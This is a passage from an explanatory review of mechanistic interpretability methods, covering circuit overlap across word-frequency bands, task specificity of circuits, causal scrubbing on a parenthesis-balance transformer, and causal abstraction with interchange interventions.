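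A more direct experiment led to the same conclusion. Makou and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last token of one prompt into a run on a prompt with words from another band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. The rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band.

The circuits aren't fully interchangeable, though. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, while circuits found with common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. That seems plausible, because the pattern did not appear in subject-verb agreement, where the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger. But it means a smaller circuit can leave out edges that matter for harder prompts, even if the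 mechanism is the same.

#### Checking that the method can detect a real difference

Makou and colleagues also needed to show that their tests would detect two different mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first token selects one of two rules. Under one rule, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy the token that followed it. Under the other, it has to ignore everything after the first token except the token being queried, and answer from a table it memorised in training.

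Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers damaged only the copying rule, and ablating the MLP blocks in those layers damaged only the memorised one. So before searching for any circuits, Makou and colleagues knew that these six models used different components for the two rules.

The same search and transfer tests then detected the difference in all six. The average Jaccard index was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules. For edges found for only one rule, the share of their benefit that carried over to the other rule was −6%, compared with 81% to 97% for the word bands.

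This makes the negative result on word frequency more convincing, but the control is an easy case because Makou and colleagues designed the task to separate the two mechanisms and kept only the models in which the separation was clear. Mechanisms in a pretrained model may share many components. ACDC also kept or removed each edge at all token positions together, so the tests could miss a model that uses the same edges at different positions for different words.

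In every model, the edges found for one band still helped slightly more on that band, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. This advantage disappeared with zero ablation and was no longer significant with mean ablation, so Makou and colleagues suspect that resampling produced it. The zero-ablation result is weak evidence for this in the three largest models, because accuracy there was already close to zero. When they repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, 94% to 99% of the benefit carried over, and only Pythia-410M had a significant advantage, of 1.9 points.

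When ACDC finds different circuits for the same behaviour, the model may contain several independent routes, or the circuits may be partial descriptions of one route. A difference between two circuits is therefore not enough to show that the model uses two mechanisms. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to ablate several of the circuits together and see whether the behaviour survives as long as one remains.

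Two circuits can also contain the same heads without doing the same computation. Makou and colleagues cite 2026 work by Franco and colleagues in which the same IOI heads, including name movers, carried different internal signals for different prompt templates.

### Whether a circuit is specific to its task

A faithful circuit may consist largely of parts the model needs for everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks, including IOI, addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They scored each model's parts with EAP-IG and with RelP, and kept the highest-scoring 10% for each of 1,000 prompts per task. A task's circuit consisted of the parts kept for at least half of its prompts.

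They then set a circuit's parts to zero and measured the loss of accuracy on 200 new prompts. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$, the specificity gap for $A$ is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \ne A}\Delta_A^B .$$

For example, if ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and ablating each of the other five circuits lowers it by 58 points on average, the gap is 2 points. A circuit specific to its task should have a large gap.

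Li and Subramani ran the experiment with two kinds of unit. In one version, the units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks. In the other, they were the individual neurons inside the MLP blocks, of which these models have 230,000 to 350,000. The third column below shows how much of a single prompt's circuit the task's circuit typically covers:

| Units | Scoring method | Share covered (median) | Specificity gap (points) |
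|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent from prompt to prompt, but ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. Circuits of neurons were much more specific to their task, but only a few of their neurons recurred across prompts. In one model, Li and Subramani also built circuits from sparse autoencoder features and got results similar to those for neurons.

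Much of the overlap comes from shared MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks had 17 components in common, and 14 of these were MLP blocks. One of the three shared heads attended mostly to the beginning-of-text token. The scoring method affected which components were in a circuit more than the task did. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an index of 0.23.

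Some tasks didn't follow the pattern. Removing the components found only in the addition circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks, so addition does seem to have its own components. Ablating the neuron circuit for IOI had no effect on IOI accuracy, so those neurons can't be a mechanism specific to the task.

These results bear on resample ablation only indirectly, because Li and Subramani did not resample. They used zero ablation and report that mean ablation led to the same conclusions. Replacing an MLP block with zeros removes everything it does, including general processing that every task needs. Resampling from a matched prompt would leave much of that processing in place, so the same components might look more specific. The mean ablation results make this less certain, because a mean also preserves the part of a component's output that is the same on every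 prompt.

Li and Subramani also measured the damage from removing a circuit, which is a different test from keeping the circuit and corrupting everything else, so their findings don't contradict a high faithfulness score. But the findings suggest caution in interpreting components that circuits share. Li and Subramani cite a 2024 study by Merullo and colleagues in which 78% of the attention heads in GPT-2 medium's IOI circuit also served a task about the colours of objects. This overlap could mean the model solves both tasks in the same way, but Li and Subramani found that circuits overlap even for tasks as different as addition and science questions. Wang and colleagues left MLP blocks out of their circuit, so it could not reveal this kind of overlap in those blocks.

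### Testing what the information means

A faithfulness score shows where task-relevant information flows, but not what that information is. The IOI circuit would have the same score whether its S-inhibition heads passed on the position of the repeated name or the name itself. Wang and colleagues needed separate experiments to find that these heads pass on both.

Causal scrubbing turns an interpretation into a resampling test. As Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues set out in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a hypothesis consists of a diagram of the supposed computation and a mapping from each step in the diagram to a part of the model. If the hypothesis claims that a part represents only one feature of the input, then replacing its output with its output on another input with the same feature should do no harm. The procedure is as follows:

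1. Choose a reference input at random, and start from the model's output.
2. For each part that the hypothesis considers important, draw another input that has the same value of the claimed feature. Compute the part's output for that input, applying the same procedure to everything that feeds into it.
3. For the parts that the hypothesis considers unimportant, draw an input completely at random.
4. Repeat this many times, and compare the average loss with that of the original model.

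Ordinary resample ablation with random inputs is a special case. It tests the hypothesis that everything outside the circuit is unimportant. That hypothesis doesn't specify what the circuit's own parts represent, so the method never swaps their values.

#### A small example

Suppose the toy network's input is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, so its outputs are 0, 3 and 7. Someone proposes that component A signals to the rest of the network only whether the input is above zero, while the direct contributions of the input and of B carry exact values.

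If this is right, A's outputs on inputs 1 and 2 should be interchangeable. A has one edge to B and another to the final sum, and causal scrubbing draws a value for each edge separately. With an input of 2, it may send the value 1 along both. B then receives 2 + 1 = 3 and adds 2, so the network outputs 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 instead of 7.

| Input | Original output | Scrubbed outputs, equally likely | Average |
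|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 | 5, 6, 6, 7 | 6 |

The outputs change, so the hypothesis is wrong about the exact output. A faithfulness test could not have detected this error, because A belongs to the circuit whichever account of what it represents is right. If the behaviour under study is only whether the output is positive, the hypothesis passes, as it should.

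Causal scrubbing compares averages, so the result here also depends on which quantity is averaged. The average output over the three inputs is 10/3 both before and after scrubbing. A researcher who measured only the average output would see no problem, but the average squared error rises from 0 to 1.

#### The parenthesis checker

Chan and colleagues tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. It has three layers with two heads each, and it classified 99.99% of the random strings they used correctly. A string is balanced if it has as many opening parentheses as closing ones and if, counting from right to left, the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones. For example, "())(" meets the first condition but not the second.

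Based on earlier work, Chan and colleagues believed that heads 1.0 and 2.0 output the result of the counting test and that head 2.1 outputs the result of the ordering test. To check this, they replaced the direct contributions of heads 1.0 and 2.0 to the final classification with those from other strings that had the same result on the counting test. They did the same for head 2.1 with the ordering test, and took all other inputs to the classification from a random string.

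They summarised the results as the percentage of loss recovered, where the original model scores 100% and shuffling the correct labels gives 0%:

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 report the count, 2.1 the order | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| Same, but 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the string starts with "(" | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
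| Same, with details of how the heads get this information | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

Adding the check on the first parenthesis improved the score, which supports that refinement. The detailed hypothesis did worse because it allows many more replacements. For example, it includes a claim about the input to head 2.1 at each position in the string. The procedure draws up to 40 of these inputs independently, and a single wrong one can make the model classify a balanced string as unbalanced.

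The percentages make the hypotheses look more successful than they are. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so a predictor that assigned every string a 26% chance of being balanced would have a loss of about 0.57. Under the detailed hypothesis, the model has more than twice that loss, although the hypothesis recovers "72%". The model's accuracy is still 82%, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced", so the high loss comes partly from wrong answers given with high confidence. Chan and colleagues warn that the percentage has little meaning as a fraction and is mainly useful for comparing hypotheses.

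#### What causal scrubbing can miss

A wrong hypothesis can score well if the feature it names usually agrees with the correct feature. The 88% result did not reveal that heads 1.0 and 2.0 also respond to the first parenthesis. Chan and colleagues found this by other means and then confirmed it with scrubbing.

Making a hypothesis more specific can also improve its score for reasons other than the accuracy of the added claims. A more specific hypothesis allows more replacements, which should normally raise the loss. In one experiment on head 2.1, however, the loss fell from 0.97 to 0.69, and Chan and colleagues did not think the added claims explained the drop. They recommend having someone actively try to disprove a hypothesis that passes.

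A vague hypothesis can easily score well. For example, the hypothesis that the whole model computes whether a string is balanced recovers 100% of the loss, because it allows replacements only between strings with the same label. It is equivalent to a circuit that contains every edge. A high score is therefore impressive only if the hypothesis allows many replacements.

The method also depends on how the researcher represents the model as a graph. Chan and colleagues allow any rewritten graph that computes the same outputs, for example one that splits a head's output into a predicted value and a remainder. This freedom lets them test claims about directions within a component, but they call it one of the biggest theoretical problems with the approach. The test also uses a feature only to decide which inputs to treat as equivalent, so it can't distinguish "this head signals that the counts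 match" from "this head signals that the counts differ". Both claims sort the strings into the same two groups.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is the more general theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a network. Suppose $\tau$ translates the network's internal states into the variables of the algorithm, $N$ is a step of the network's computation and $A$ is the corresponding step of the algorithm. For every internal state $h$, the two should agree:

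$$\tau(N(h)) = A(\tau(h)).$$

Running the network and then translating the result should give the same answer as translating first and then running the algorithm. The two answers should also match when a researcher intervenes on corresponding variables in the network and the algorithm. Makou and colleagues explain that Geiger and colleagues' 2025 framework describes both activation patching and path patching in these same terms.

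Causal scrubbing makes replacements that should change nothing if the hypothesis is right. An interchange intervention can also insert a different value and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In the toy network, putting A's output on input 1 into a run on input 2 gives 5, as expected if A carries the exact input. If A signaled only whether the input is above zero, the result would be 7.

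Researchers measure success by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Méloux and colleagues found that even a perfect score doesn't identify a unique explanation. In their XOR network, they found 159 ways to match two different algorithms to groups of neurons with 100% accuracy, and each algorithm had at least one of these matches. When they repeated the search in other small networks, fewer than 2% of those networks had exactly one perfect match.

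They point out that this accuracy measure only partly implements the theory. Full causal abstraction requires the algorithm to account for all of the network's internal states, and researchers must give a causal justification for any component they leave out. An interchange test on a few chosen neurons does not require this for the rest of the network. Méloux and colleagues suggest that enforcing the requirement could rule out some of the competing explanations, but they leave open whether any realistic set of criteria would leave just one.
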